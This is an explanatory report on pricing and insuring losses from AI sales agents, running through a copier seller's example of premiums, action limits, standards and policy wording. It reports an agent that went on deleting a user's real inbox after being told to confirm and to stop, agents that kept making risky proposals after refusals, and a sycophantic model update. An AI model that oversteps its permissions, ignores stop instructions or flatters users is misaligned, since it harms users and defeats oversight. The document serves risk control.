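The fall from $17,700 to $569 is much less convincing, because the simulation makes the trace unrealistically informative. For each episode, the software picked the true chance of failure and then generated a trace from it, adding only a little random noise. As a result, the risk estimates ranked episodes almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948.

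Real traces are much harder to score accurately. On 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, the same scoring method achieved an AUC of 0.637, which means it would rate a bad episode as riskier than a good one about 64% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a more complex model that learned from the sequence of actions achieved only 68%.

The simulated price also uses each episode's own trace, which doesn't exist until the agent has acted. An insurer selling an annual policy would have to predict next year's episodes from last year's, and its error would probably be larger.

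The losses are also artificial. No insurer has published a large set of claims over AI agents, so Xu and colleagues used fixed rules to assign a dollar loss to each trace, with 31 public cases as a guide to scale. The method also greatly reduced the pricing error on 1,000 real coding traces. But the pricing method and the rules for the "correct" loss share many components, so their results would partly match even if both were wrong.

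An expert review offers some reassurance. The reviewer checked 300 of the coding traces, including all those that the rules rated as high risk, and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. But the labels were already filled in, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. The reviewer gave the reasoning behind the losses a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the review supports the direction of their labels but not the dollar amounts.

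They also tested whether traces could prevent losses. One system requested human review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. It sent 18.8% of the 1,000 coding episodes to review and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler rule that stopped every delete, database or financial action intervened in 25.7% of episodes and left a higher average loss of $5,018 in the worst 5%. Better pricing alone did not reduce these losses, because a premium only determines who pays for them.

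The comparison between the two rules is more useful than the 72% cut. Nobody reviewed these episodes before the agent acted, so that figure depends on how much loss the researchers assumed a review would prevent.

Xu and colleagues expect their method to work only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions, which describes a sales agent fairly well. But the method would be poorly suited to the seller's main problem, which is a wrong quote. An agent that quotes $3,600 for a copier because of a wrong price file takes the same steps as one that quotes the right price. Both read the file and send a message, so the method would give both quotes the same score, even though it would account for a message being hard to take back. The insurer would need to compare each quote with an authorised price, which the trace alone may not contain.

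### The seller's premium at different probabilities

The premium rises in proportion to the chance of the repeated error. With 10 price updates a year instead of 50, that chance would be 1%, and with 100 it would be 10%. The last column below applies the premium formula from the database case to a whole year of the seller's claims, although Xu and colleagues designed it for single episodes.

| Annual chance | Expected claims | Premium if 60% goes to claims | Premium with a charge for the worst 5% |
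| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $10,000 | $16,700 | $70,550 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $83,300 | $352,550 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $166,700 | $405,050 |

The figures in the last column are so high because, when the chance of a $1 million claim is 5% or more, every one of the worst 5% of years includes one. Few sellers would pay $352,550 for cover that pays out $50,000 on average. An insurer with many similar customers wouldn't need to charge that much, because the customers' bad years would usually fall at different times.

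Premiums still need to include some charge for bad years. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, premiums without one covered claims and costs in only 4.5% of cases. The largest charge they tested raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

A wrong estimate can be expensive for either side. If the insurer charges $83,300 and the true chance of a claim is 10%, it pays out an average of $100,000 a year, or 120% of the premium, before its own expenses. If the true chance is 1%, only 12% of the premium goes to claims, and the seller pays five times what it should.

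Even at the right price, insurance raises the seller's average costs. Without the policy, the seller loses an average of $140,000 a year. With it, the seller pays $83,300 in premium, $40,000 for the separate errors and an average of $50,000 for the half of the repeated error that the policy doesn't cover, or $173,300 in total. But the cost of the worst year falls from $2,040,000 to about $1,123,000. That reduction is worth the extra $33,300 a year to a seller that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one. A seller that could absorb the larger loss probably shouldn't buy the policy.

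### Failures that many customers share

Suppose an insurer sells this policy to 1,000 sellers, and their errors are independent. It expects 50 claims a year, and in most years it will get between 36 and 64. That range is narrow enough for the $83.3 million in premiums to cover the claims comfortably.

Now suppose that all 1,000 sellers use the same vendor. There is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes every agent give the same wrong discount, and each seller's own mistakes bring its total chance of a claim to 5%, as before. Expected claims are still $50,000 per seller, but in the year of the faulty update the insurer owes $1 billion, which is 12 years of premiums.

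Adding more customers doesn't help. The standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from the average. For independent losses, the standard deviation of the average claim per policy shrinks as the number of policies grows. With a shared cause, it soon stops shrinking:

| Number of policies | Independent errors | With a 1% chance of a shared failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $218,000 | $218,000 |
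| 100 | $21,800 | $97,500 |
| 10,000 | $2,180 | $95,500 |

Xu and colleagues give the general formula. If the shared failure has probability q, the variance of the average claim (the square of its standard deviation) approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (average claim in a shared failure − average claim otherwise)²

The number of policies does not appear in this expression. In the example, q is 1% and the average claim is $1 million in a shared failure and about $40,400 otherwise, so the square root of the expression is about $95,500.

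Many AI agents could plausibly fail at the same time because they depend on the same suppliers. Trout and colleagues cite figures showing that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have over 80% of the market for models that companies build on. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it a week later. A similar update to a model that many sales agents used could make all of them easier to talk into a discount.

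Correlation may be lower than market shares suggest, because each developer offers several models with different weaknesses, and many companies keep a second developer's model ready as a backup. But a backup helps mainly when the first model stops working. If the first model keeps working but starts making overly generous commitments, the company may not think to switch.

An insurer can charge for this risk through the accumulation loading in the formula. Regulators commonly expect insurers to have enough money to cover a 1-in-200-year loss, and this shared failure happens once in 100 years, so the insurer would need enough to cover it. That would take about $917,000 per policy beyond the premiums. If investors want an 8% annual return for putting that money at risk, each policy would cost about $73,300 more. The premium would rise from $83,300 to $156,700, a loading of 1.88, even though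 the seller's own risk hasn't changed.

The insurer could avoid much of that cost by spreading its policies across sellers that use different vendors and models. It could also exclude the shared failure from coverage. Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach for now is to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). That exclusion might keep the premium near $83,300, but it could also apply to a discount that the model made up, leaving the seller uninsured against one of its main risks.

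## Setting the action limits and other controls that insurers ask for

The office-equipment seller's calculated premium of $83,300 comes entirely from one event, a wrong discount that its agent repeats in 5,000 orders. The seller can reduce the loss from that event with action limits. Ordinary software that every request from the agent passes through has to enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

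The table lists seven controls in the order they apply to a transaction. For each, it shows what the repeated error would cost if the seller had only that control.

| Control | Example | Cost of the repeated error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions | Agent can quote but can't edit the price list | $2 million |
| Maximum per order | $400 off | $2 million |
| Daily total | $25,000 of discounts, with the error found in two days | $50,000 |
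| Human approval | Discounts above $500 | $2 million |
| Fresh check before execution | Software reads the price file again | $2 million if the file is wrong |
| Record | Log of every quote | $2 million |
| Stop or reverse | Someone stops the agent after 500 orders | $200,000 |

Only the daily total and the stop make much difference here. The other controls deal with other losses or help the seller recover its money.

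### Permissions and the maximum per order

Narrow permissions prevent commitments outside the agent's job. A sales agent needs to read prices, send quotes and take orders, but it doesn't need to hire staff or pay suppliers, so the seller should give it no tools for either. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends checking every tool call against a written policy before it runs.

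This control fails when a permitted tool can do more than its name suggests. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) tests a system that sets aside part of a budget against the possible loss from each action. One test sent a command to delete a database table through a general-purpose tool. An early version of the system set aside 230 units instead of the 1,000 it required for deletions, and the command ran. The corrected version classifies requests by what they will do. A seller can make the same mistake by removing its agent's discount tool but still letting the agent edit invoices.

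A cap on the discount per order limits the size of each mistake. With a $400 cap, a customer can't talk the agent into taking 80% off a $4,000 copier, which would cost the seller $3,200. But the cap doesn't limit the number of mistakes. All 5,000 orders in the running example are within it, and together they cost the seller $2 million. To hold the loss to $50,000, the seller would have to cap discounts at $10 a copier, and the agent could hardly negotiate.

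The same weakness appeared in Chen's tests with a single customer. The system refused a $500 refund but allowed ten $50 coupons, because each coupon was within its limit for small payments.

### A total across all orders

A daily limit on total discounts restricts the number of mistakes as well as their size. The software adds up the discounts the agent has given that day and either refuses any discount that would take the total above $25,000 or passes it to a person. At $400 per order, the agent can discount 62 orders a day on its own.

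Chen closes the coupon loophole by basing the amount set aside on the customer's total:

Reserve = 1.5 × (total − $50), or zero if the total is below $50

The reserve for $500 is 675 units, whether the customer gets it as one refund or ten coupons. Chen (2026) proves the general result in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*. If the charge for each action is the increase in a function of the running total, the charges add up to the function's final value minus its starting value, however many steps the agent takes.

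With the formula alone, an agent that had a budget of 500 units and issued coupons one at a time could give away seven, worth $350, before the eighth exceeded the budget. The system therefore checks the whole set before it releases any. A shop can't do this when orders arrive over two days, so it has to accept some loss before the ceiling takes effect.

The seller needs one total for all its customers. The coupon fix keeps a separate total for each customer, so if 5,000 customers got one discount each, there would be 5,000 totals of $400 and none would look unusual. If the seller runs several copies of the agent, they must share one total, or each will have the full allowance to spend. The total should also cover the last 24 hours, because one that resets at midnight lets an error use up two days' allowance within minutes.

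The most dangerous flaw is a discount total calculated from the same price file the agent uses. If someone mistakenly enters the copier's price as $3,600, the agent quotes $3,600 and the software records no discount, so the ceiling never takes effect. The seller should measure discounts against a price that an error in the file can't change, such as the last one a manager approved.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stricter way to enforce a total limit. In its example, a travel agent has a budget of €2,000 including fees, and before each booking it must supply a mathematical proof that it will stay within that budget. A small program checks the proof and blocks the booking if the proof is wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot correct a mistake in the agreement itself. If the seller typed a limit of $250,000 instead of $25,000,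 the software would enforce the $250,000 limit.

### Human approval above a threshold

Human approval suits large, rare commitments, such as an order for 200 copiers, but does little about many small ones. If an agent mistakenly offers 5,000 discounts of $400 each, a reviewer who checks only commitments above $500 sees none of them. Lowering the threshold to $300 sends the reviewer all 5,000 requests, each of which looks like an ordinary discount.

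People also approve requests they should refuse. In August 2026, Yan had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

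| | Approved every action | AI model reviewed first | Wrote rules in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excess actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of requests for approval | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |

The group with rules blocked the least because most of its rules (114 of 140) were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later. In that group, 148 excess actions went ahead, 133 after the user approved them and 15 automatically. The "never" rules blocked all 31 excess actions they applied to.

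The experiment was a scripted simulation with no real money at stake, and sales managers might be more careful than the participants. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the one with AI review could be due to chance. Even so, the people who reviewed every action let 40% of the excess actions through. The seller should therefore use fixed refusals wherever it can state the limit in advance, and keep human approval for cases that need judgment. It can also give reviewers more useful information, such as "This would be the 63rd discount today", instead of showing them only a single order for a $3,600 copier.

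### The last check, the record and the stop

Software should reread the current price and limits just before the agent confirms an order. This check would have stopped the procurement agent that spent $18,000 after its owner had lowered its limit to $10,000. Chen's system links each approval to the data behind it and cancels the approval if that data changes. The check fails when the current data is wrong, because rereading a price file that contains an error returns the same wrong price.

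The seller needs a record of what the agent did to claim against its vendor or insurer and to find the customers affected. *Response to Consultation*, which AIUC submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities) in July 2026, recommends recording inputs, tool use, permissions, approvals and results. It advises companies to treat a model's explanation of its reasoning as unverified.

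Logs are useful only if someone reads them. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) points out that rules restrict what a system may do but don't show whether its behaviour has drifted from what the company tested. For example, an agent's average discount could rise from 4% to 9% while every order stays within the limits. Comparing the logged discounts each week would reveal the change.

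Stopping the agent helps only once somebody has noticed the error, and reaching the daily limit can alert staff. At 100 orders an hour, the agent would reach that limit in under 40 minutes. Reversing orders is less reliable, because accepted orders usually bind the seller.

### Pricing each action against a safer one

A fixed limit treats a $300 refund for a routine return in the same way as a $300 refund on an order flagged for fraud. Chen's Authority Frontier study instead limits the total risk that the agent may take:

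1. Software sorts each proposed action into one of seven classes by its effect, from reading data to making a commitment to an outsider.
2. Reading data, adding records and making small payments go ahead. Every other class has a fixed, safer alternative. A large refund, for example, becomes a draft for a person to approve.
3. The software estimates how much more the action could lose than the safer alternative, then adds a margin for error. The result is the action's reserve.
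4. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and the budget falls by that amount. If it doesn't fit, the agent takes the safer alternative.

With a budget of 1,000 units, a $500 refund with a reserve of 675 would go ahead and leave 325, so a second refund of the same size would go to a person. The budget doesn't recover if the first refund turns out to be correct. This rule is deliberately cautious, so the agent will sometimes run out of budget without having lost any money.

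Chen tested the system on a simulated refund desk with five cases, including a routine return and a refund flagged for fraud. Chen counted refusals of legitimate requests among the losses, because otherwise a system that refused everything would have looked best. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's actions that went ahead, weighted by how consequential each action was.

| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
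| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |

The fixed cap released about as much authority as the budget of 700 but lost nearly twice as much money. A company can also use the table to choose a budget. Raising it from 200 to 400 released another 23 percentage points of authority and added $10 of loss, while raising it from 400 to 700 released another 14 points and added $95.

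Chen replayed 30 recorded conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o handled airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test. With a budget of 500, 12 of the 48 actions that needed a reserve went ahead, which released only 4% of the agent's authority. A budget of 750 was large enough to allow flight bookings, and the estimated loss rose from 25 units to 356. Releasing half the authority took a budget of about 1,000, compared with 289 for the refund desk. The largest budget tested, 2,500, released only 79%. A company that raises a limit in small steps may therefore see little change until one step exposes it to a new kind of loss.

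These results support the idea of a budget, but five invented cases aren't enough for the office-equipment seller to decide how large its own should be. The recorded agents also couldn't react to a refusal, as real ones do. In a separate live test with three models and a database, the agents averaged between 1.0 and 2.4 further risky proposals after the first refusal. The system blocked the loss in all 30 low-budget runs, but an agent that keeps trying is more likely to find a gap in a weaker control.

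### What insurers require and what they only advise

An insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the seller has broken a requirement, whereas a seller that ignores the insurer's advice may lose a discount on its premium. A control becomes a requirement if the seller promises it on the application form, if the policy makes it a condition of cover, or if cover depends on a certificate. Trout and colleagues write that in cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented security certificate can lead to a dispute over cover. They add that companies often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes through honest misunderstanding. If the seller writes on the form that a manager approves every discount above 8%, but its agent gives 10% off without approval, the insurer may refuse to pay for the kind of error the seller bought the policy to cover.

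There is little public evidence of insurers setting binding requirements for AI agents. ElevenLabs had to pass AIUC-1's tests to get its policy, Munich Re examines a model before guaranteeing its performance, and some insurers cover a company only if it discloses how it uses and manages AI. The public accounts of these arrangements don't specify a maximum refund, a daily total or an approval threshold.

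Trout and colleagues, who include four employees of the insurer QBE, give a more detailed list, but they present it as questions that underwriters may want to ask:

- Does the agent recommend actions or carry them out, and how much human oversight does it have?
- Who manages AI risk, what powers do they have, and what is their track record?
- Can the company limit the rate of actions, restrict access and restore an earlier version?
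- Does it keep test results, incident logs and a response plan?
- How often do human reviewers overrule the agent?

The paper offers this as advice. It also recommends that industry bodies write model application forms and a rating schedule for AI agents, which suggests that underwriters don't yet have a standard version of either.

The list also includes the "rule of two", which says an agent should be able to do at most two of these things: read untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. A typical sales agent does all three, because it reads customers' messages, sees their accounts and sends binding quotes. An underwriter who applied the rule strictly would ask the seller to remove one of these abilities. The last is the easiest to restrict, since the seller can have separate software confirm each order.

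Underwriters may be asking too little of their customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey they cite, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the comparison is rough. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy.

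The seller should fill in the application from its actual software settings, because a policy document may describe controls that nobody has switched on.

### AIUC-1 and the alternatives

AIUC-1 is the closest thing to a published list of controls that an insurer might recognise. AIUC attached the 15 July 2026 version to its submission to the Financial Stability Board. The standard changes every quarter, so a buyer should check which version a certificate refers to.

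| Subject | AIUC-1, July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Agent actions | Restrict the agent to authorised tools and systems, and prevent unauthorised actions and decisions |
| Testing | Test internally before major changes; have outside experts test tool use and made-up answers at least every three months |
| Human oversight | Human review of risky outputs and real-time intervention are optional; human approval of sensitive actions is supplemental |
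| Records | Log the agent's actions and outputs |
| Failure plan | Name who responds if made-up answers cause customers substantial financial loss |

Accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, and lists "rate or transaction limits" among the evidence a company could show. A seller whose only limit is a $400 maximum per order would therefore seem to qualify, even though that limit would stop none of the 5,000 mistaken orders. The company also chooses the amount of the limit. Because the main human controls are optional or supplemental, a certificate does not by itself prove that anyone approves the agent's commitments or can interrupt it.

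A vendor's certificate proves even less about the seller. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that such certificates do not show whether a particular use is properly configured, and that relying on a few testing firms could create "correlated false confidence". The warning deserves some weight because it goes against AIUC's commercial interest.

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives. Three of the researchers work for AIUC, so their comparison warrants some caution, though it is based on the published text of each standard. ISO here means the International Organization for Standardization, not the unrelated Insurance Services Office, which writes policy forms.

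| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | International Organization for Standardization | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Cloud Security Alliance | AIUC |
| Certificate available | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revised | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Quarterly |
| Reliability tests | Required, no pass mark | Recommended, no pass mark | Required, no pass mark | Required, with pass marks |
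| Made-up answers | Not mentioned | Named, with suggested safeguards | Covered by a general check on outputs | Specific safeguards and outside tests |

AIUC-1 is the most specific of the four, but also more burdensome and harder to keep up with. ISO 42001 is mainly about how a company manages AI, so it could help show that somebody is responsible for price changes, but not that the discount ceiling works. STAR for AI focuses on cybersecurity, so it would be more relevant if a hacker raised the agent's limits.

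The NIST framework may matter most in a US lawsuit. Trout and colleagues expect courts to refer to it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, because US courts tend to prefer free frameworks from public bodies. A seller accused of a careless misstatement would therefore want records that follow the NIST framework, even if its insurer prefers an AIUC-1 certificate.

An underwriter would learn more about the $2 million error from a test of the seller's own ceiling, using a deliberately wrong price, than from any certificate, so none of the four replaces that test.

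### The seller's premium after limits

Suppose the seller limits its agent to $25,000 a day in exceptional discounts, meaning reductions below the price a manager has approved, and finds errors within two days. The repeated error then costs at most $50,000, of which the insurer pays $25,000 after the deductible. If the error has a 5% chance of happening each year, the insurer's expected annual claims fall from $50,000 to $1,250. If 60% of the premium goes to claims, the premium falls from $83,300 to about $2,100.

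This assumes that the policy treats both days as one claim. If each day is a separate claim, each loss falls within the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

The insurer would probably charge more than $2,100, because the ceiling might not work. If it had a 10% chance of failing when needed, and the loss then reached the full $2 million, expected claims would be:

5% × (90% × $25,000 + 10% × $1 million) = $6,125

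The premium would be about $10,200, mostly to cover the chance that the ceiling fails. If that chance were 1%, the premium would be about $2,900. Convincing evidence that the ceiling works could therefore save the seller about $7,300 a year, which might well pay for an independent test.

An insurer may prefer a simple percentage discount. If it took 25% off, as a cyber insurer might for good security, the premium would be $62,500. That price would make sense only if the insurer expected the ceiling to fail about three times in four. The seller should install the ceiling even without a discount, because it cuts the average cost of the repeated error from $100,000 a year to $2,500. The discount would save another $20,800.

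Controls also cost money, mostly in staff time and lost sales. Suppose the agent gives 4,000 legitimate exceptional discounts a year, each review takes $5 of staff time, and 2% of customers who wait for a review buy elsewhere, costing the company $500 in profit each. Suppose also that legitimate business reaches the ceiling on ten busy days a year, affecting 20 customers each time.

| Control | Discounts reviewed | Staff time | Lost sales | Total cost |
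| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review every exceptional discount | 4,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Review only above the daily ceiling | 200 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

Reviewing everything would also catch some of the 100 separate errors. But if reviewers caught 60% of them, the rate in Yan's most successful group, the seller would spend an extra $57,000 to save $24,000.

A much tighter ceiling isn't worth it either. A limit of $5,000 a day would reduce the cost of the repeated error from $50,000 to $10,000, saving an average of $2,000 a year, but four extra lost sales would cancel that out.

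## Finding the losses that no contract or policy covers

The daily ceiling on discounts could fail, so the office-equipment seller still needs to know who would pay if its agent repeated a $400 discount in 5,000 orders. To find out, it can check that event against each of its contracts and policies and record what each would pay. Someone who reads the policies one at a time can miss a gap, because they may find an exclusion in one and assume that another covers the loss.

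Suppose the seller has bought a policy for AI errors that pays the difference between the price its agent agreed to and the lowest price the seller authorised. The orders are binding, and the seller honours them.

| Contract or policy | Pays towards the $2 million | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of sale | $0 | They give no right to correct a wrong price |
| Agreement with the AI vendor | Up to $60,000 | Only if the vendor promised a working discount limit and its software ignored it |
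| General liability, cyber, crime, and directors' and officers' policies | $0 | Nobody was hurt, hacked the agent, committed fraud or sued a director |
| Errors and omissions policy | $0 | It excludes wrong prices and discounts |
| Policy for AI errors | $1 million or $0 | It depends on whether the 5,000 orders count as one claim |

Insurers increasingly deny errors and omissions claims over refunds or prices that an AI system wrongly promised, according to Jeziorski (2026) in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*. Jeziorski works for Founder Shield, a broker that sells AI cover, and gives no figures. But the claim is consistent with a Lloyd's Market Association report that Francis-Pike and colleagues summarise, which suggests that an underwriter may cover a professional's failure to notice an AI error, but not a fault in the company's own systems. If an agent works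 without review, there is no such human failure to cover.

The seller should also record which policy pays first if two could apply. Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance Coverage Part* (2023), a specimen US wording, pays only in excess of any other valid insurance. If both policies have that clause, each insurer can send the seller to the other. Courts often make both insurers contribute, but the seller has to wait. Some newer AI insurance products set rules in advance for splitting a loss with a cyber or errors and omissions policy, according to Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (2026).

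Legal costs can reduce the payment too. Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Technology Errors and Omissions Coverage Form* (2014) counts claim expenses towards the policy limit. Under that rule, a seller with a $1 million limit and $150,000 of legal costs would have $850,000 left for the loss.

### After the loss

A seller can forfeit these payments within days by replying to customers or hiring specialists before it has spoken to its insurers. It should take roughly these steps, doing the first two at once:

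1. Stop the agent and withdraw every offer that customers haven't accepted. The agent should also stop answering complaints, or it may promise compensation.
2. Copy the price file, instructions, discount settings, model version and conversations before anyone restores an earlier version of the agent, because the restoration may overwrite them.
3. Notify every insurer whose policy might apply, in writing, including those that will probably refuse. Embroker's errors and omissions cover applies only if the customer first makes the claim, and the company reports it, during the policy period or an agreed extension. A written demand for damages counts as a claim, so the first one may be an email to customer service.
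4. Get the insurers' consent before admitting fault, settling or hiring specialists. Liability policies commonly require this. Corvus Insurance pays certain costs of limiting damage and preserving evidence only if it has agreed to them in writing beforehand.
5. Write to the vendor, describe the suspected breach and ask it to keep its logs. The seller should not accept a credit "in full settlement", because that could end its own claim and the insurer's.

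The fourth step is difficult when 5,000 customers are waiting for their copiers. The seller can send a neutral reply that gives a date for an answer, but it will lose goodwill if the insurer takes a month to decide. It would be better for the two to agree beforehand that the seller may honour mistaken orders up to a set amount without the insurer's approval.

A loss may also go uncovered when the seller renews its policy, even with the same insurer. Suppose the seller's chief executive learns of the error in December but tells nobody, and the customers claim in January, after the new policy has begun. The old policy doesn't apply, because nobody made or reported a claim in time. The new one may not apply either, because Embroker excludes claims from circumstances that senior executives knew about before the policy began.

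### The insurer's right to recover from the vendor

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the seller's rights against whoever caused the loss (subrogation). The insurer's claim is no better than the seller's was, so if the vendor's liability is capped at $60,000, the insurer can't recover more than that from the vendor.

A vendor agreement can remove this right through a waiver of subrogation, in which the seller agrees that its insurers won't pursue the vendor. Many policies allow a waiver signed before the loss. If the seller gives up the right afterwards, the insurer may reduce or refuse payment. Some waivers also release the vendor from any loss the seller has insured, which could defeat the seller's own claim against the vendor. The seller should show the clause to its insurer before signing.

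The seller and the insurer may also compete for the vendor's money. Suppose the seller has negotiated a $1 million cap for failed discount limits, and the vendor pays all of it. If the seller is entitled to that money first, it recovers its full $2 million, half from the vendor and half from the insurer. If the insurer is entitled to it first, it gets back the $1 million it paid, and the seller still loses $1 million. Many US states put the policyholder first, but the policy can often change that order. A waiver that binds only the insurer could therefore help the seller, though the insurer might charge more for the policy.

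### One claim or 5,000

The way the policy counts claims matters even more. The table shows who bears the $2 million, assuming that the seller keeps whatever the vendor pays:

| How the policy counts the orders | Insurer | Vendor | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One claim of $2 million | $1 million | At most $60,000 | At least $940,000 |
| 5,000 claims of $400 | $0 | At most $60,000 | At least $1.94 million |

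If the orders count as one claim, the insurer pays its full $1 million limit. If each order counts as a separate claim, every claim falls below the $25,000 deductible and the insurer pays nothing. In that case, the seller would have paid an $83,300 premium for a policy that could not cover the event it was bought for.

The result falls in between if, for example, 50 dealers each bought 100 copiers and the policy counts one claim per customer. Each claim is then $40,000, and the insurer pays $15,000 on each, or $750,000 in total. The insurer pays nothing on a claim with fewer than 63 orders.

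An aggregation clause decides whether related losses count as one claim or many. The closest precedent for the seller is *Lloyds TSB*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 2003. Banks had sold people private pensions without giving them proper advice. According to Mondaq's *Counting claims after Lloyds TSB*, they paid £125 million on 22,000 claims. The average was about £5,700 and no customer's claim exceeded £35,000, but the policy had a £1 million deductible per claim.

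The policy combined claims that resulted from "any single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The banks argued that one failure, poor training, had caused all the claims. Two lower courts ruled for the banks, but the House of Lords ruled 5–0 for the insurer, as CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* explains. The policy covered breaches that made a bank liable to a customer. Poor training alone did not make a bank liable, but each piece of bad advice did.

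That reasoning is bad for the copier seller. Loading a wrong price file resembles poor training, because each customer's claim comes from an individual quote, not from the file.

In a later case, two law firms had released investors' money to the developers of holiday resorts in Turkey and Morocco without adequate security. The 214 investors claimed over £10 million. The policy paid at most £3 million per claim, and the insurer wanted all the claims treated as one under a clause covering "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions". Toulson (2017), in *AIG Europe Limited (Appellant) v Woodman and others (Respondents)*, wrote for the UK Supreme Court that similarity is not enough and that the transactions must in some way fit together. The investors in each resort had funded a common project and shared a trust, so the claims for each resort counted as one. The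 two resorts were separate, so on the facts before the court there were two claims and up to £6 million of cover.

Some policies use broader wording. One combined all losses from "one source or original cause", and a court accepted that poor training could be such a cause, according to Devereux Chambers' *Watch your Words*.

| Wording | Probable result for the copier orders |
| --- | --- |
| A single act, or a related series of acts | 5,000 claims |
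| Similar acts in related transactions | Unclear, because the buyers have nothing to do with each other |
| One source or original cause | One claim |

The seller has a reasonable argument for combining claims even under the narrowest wording. Toulson recalls that Hobhouse, one of the judges in *Lloyds TSB*, would have combined claims from customers who were all misled by the same document. Another judge, Hoffmann, took a narrower view, and the other three didn't decide the point. An agent that repeats one wrong price is more like a misleading document than like thousands of separate conversations with human advisers.

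Even the broadest wording may not help if the agent invents its discounts. Devereux Chambers explains that people who make similar mistakes may share an original cause if they acted on a common misunderstanding, but not if they made the mistakes independently. An agent that keeps reading the same wrong price file is clearly acting on a common misunderstanding. If customers talk an agent into discounts in 5,000 different ways, the insurer can argue that each discount was a separate decision, and the seller can reply that the same model made them all.

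The seller can avoid the argument by naming the cause in the policy, as Trout and colleagues suggest. The clause could say that all losses from the same wrong price or discount rule count as one claim, no matter when the customers ordered. It shouldn't combine all the agent's errors in a year. That would be harmless under the seller's annual limit, but if the limit applied to each claim, two unrelated errors would share one limit.

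### When one failure affects many companies

Insurers want to combine or exclude related losses partly because of accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses at many insured companies at once. Most business use of AI depends on three model developers, so a faulty update from one of them could affect thousands of policyholders. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers now exclude events in which a single AI failure affects many customers.

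This is sensible for an insurer, because selling more policies doesn't spread a loss that hits everyone. But it removes the seller's insurance when the vendor is least able to help. If the same update hits the vendor's other customers, they will all claim at once, and the vendor may not have enough money to pay even the capped amounts.

Trout and colleagues, who favour excluding failures of the underlying model, warn that insurers can't enforce such an exclusion without good records. If the seller's policy has one, the result depends on what went wrong:

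| What went wrong | Evidence needed | AI policy | Vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model invented a 10% discount, and the seller had set no limit | The agent's inputs and outputs | Excluded | $0 |
| The seller's price file was wrong | The file the agent read | Pays | $0 |
| The seller had set a 5% limit in the vendor's software, which ignored it | The limit in force and the quote sent | Pays, unless the insurer also blames the model | Up to $60,000 |
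| Nobody knows | No usable records | Disputed | Probably $0 |

An investigator could separate the first two causes by sending the same messages to the model without the seller's software. The investigator would also check what data the agent had retrieved and whether the seller's instructions had made the discount more likely. If the seller had written "never lose a sale over price", the discount would look more like a configuration error.

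These tests may be impossible by the time of the claim because the developer has withdrawn the model or a web page that misled the agent has changed. A model's answers also vary. If it invents a discount in 1% of conversations, an investigator needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Few claims will justify that work, but the records should exist for those that do.

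Missing records may help the seller in a dispute with its insurer, because the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies. But they weaken the seller's claim against the vendor, because the seller has to prove the breach. The seller could also lose coverage for not keeping logs that the policy requires.

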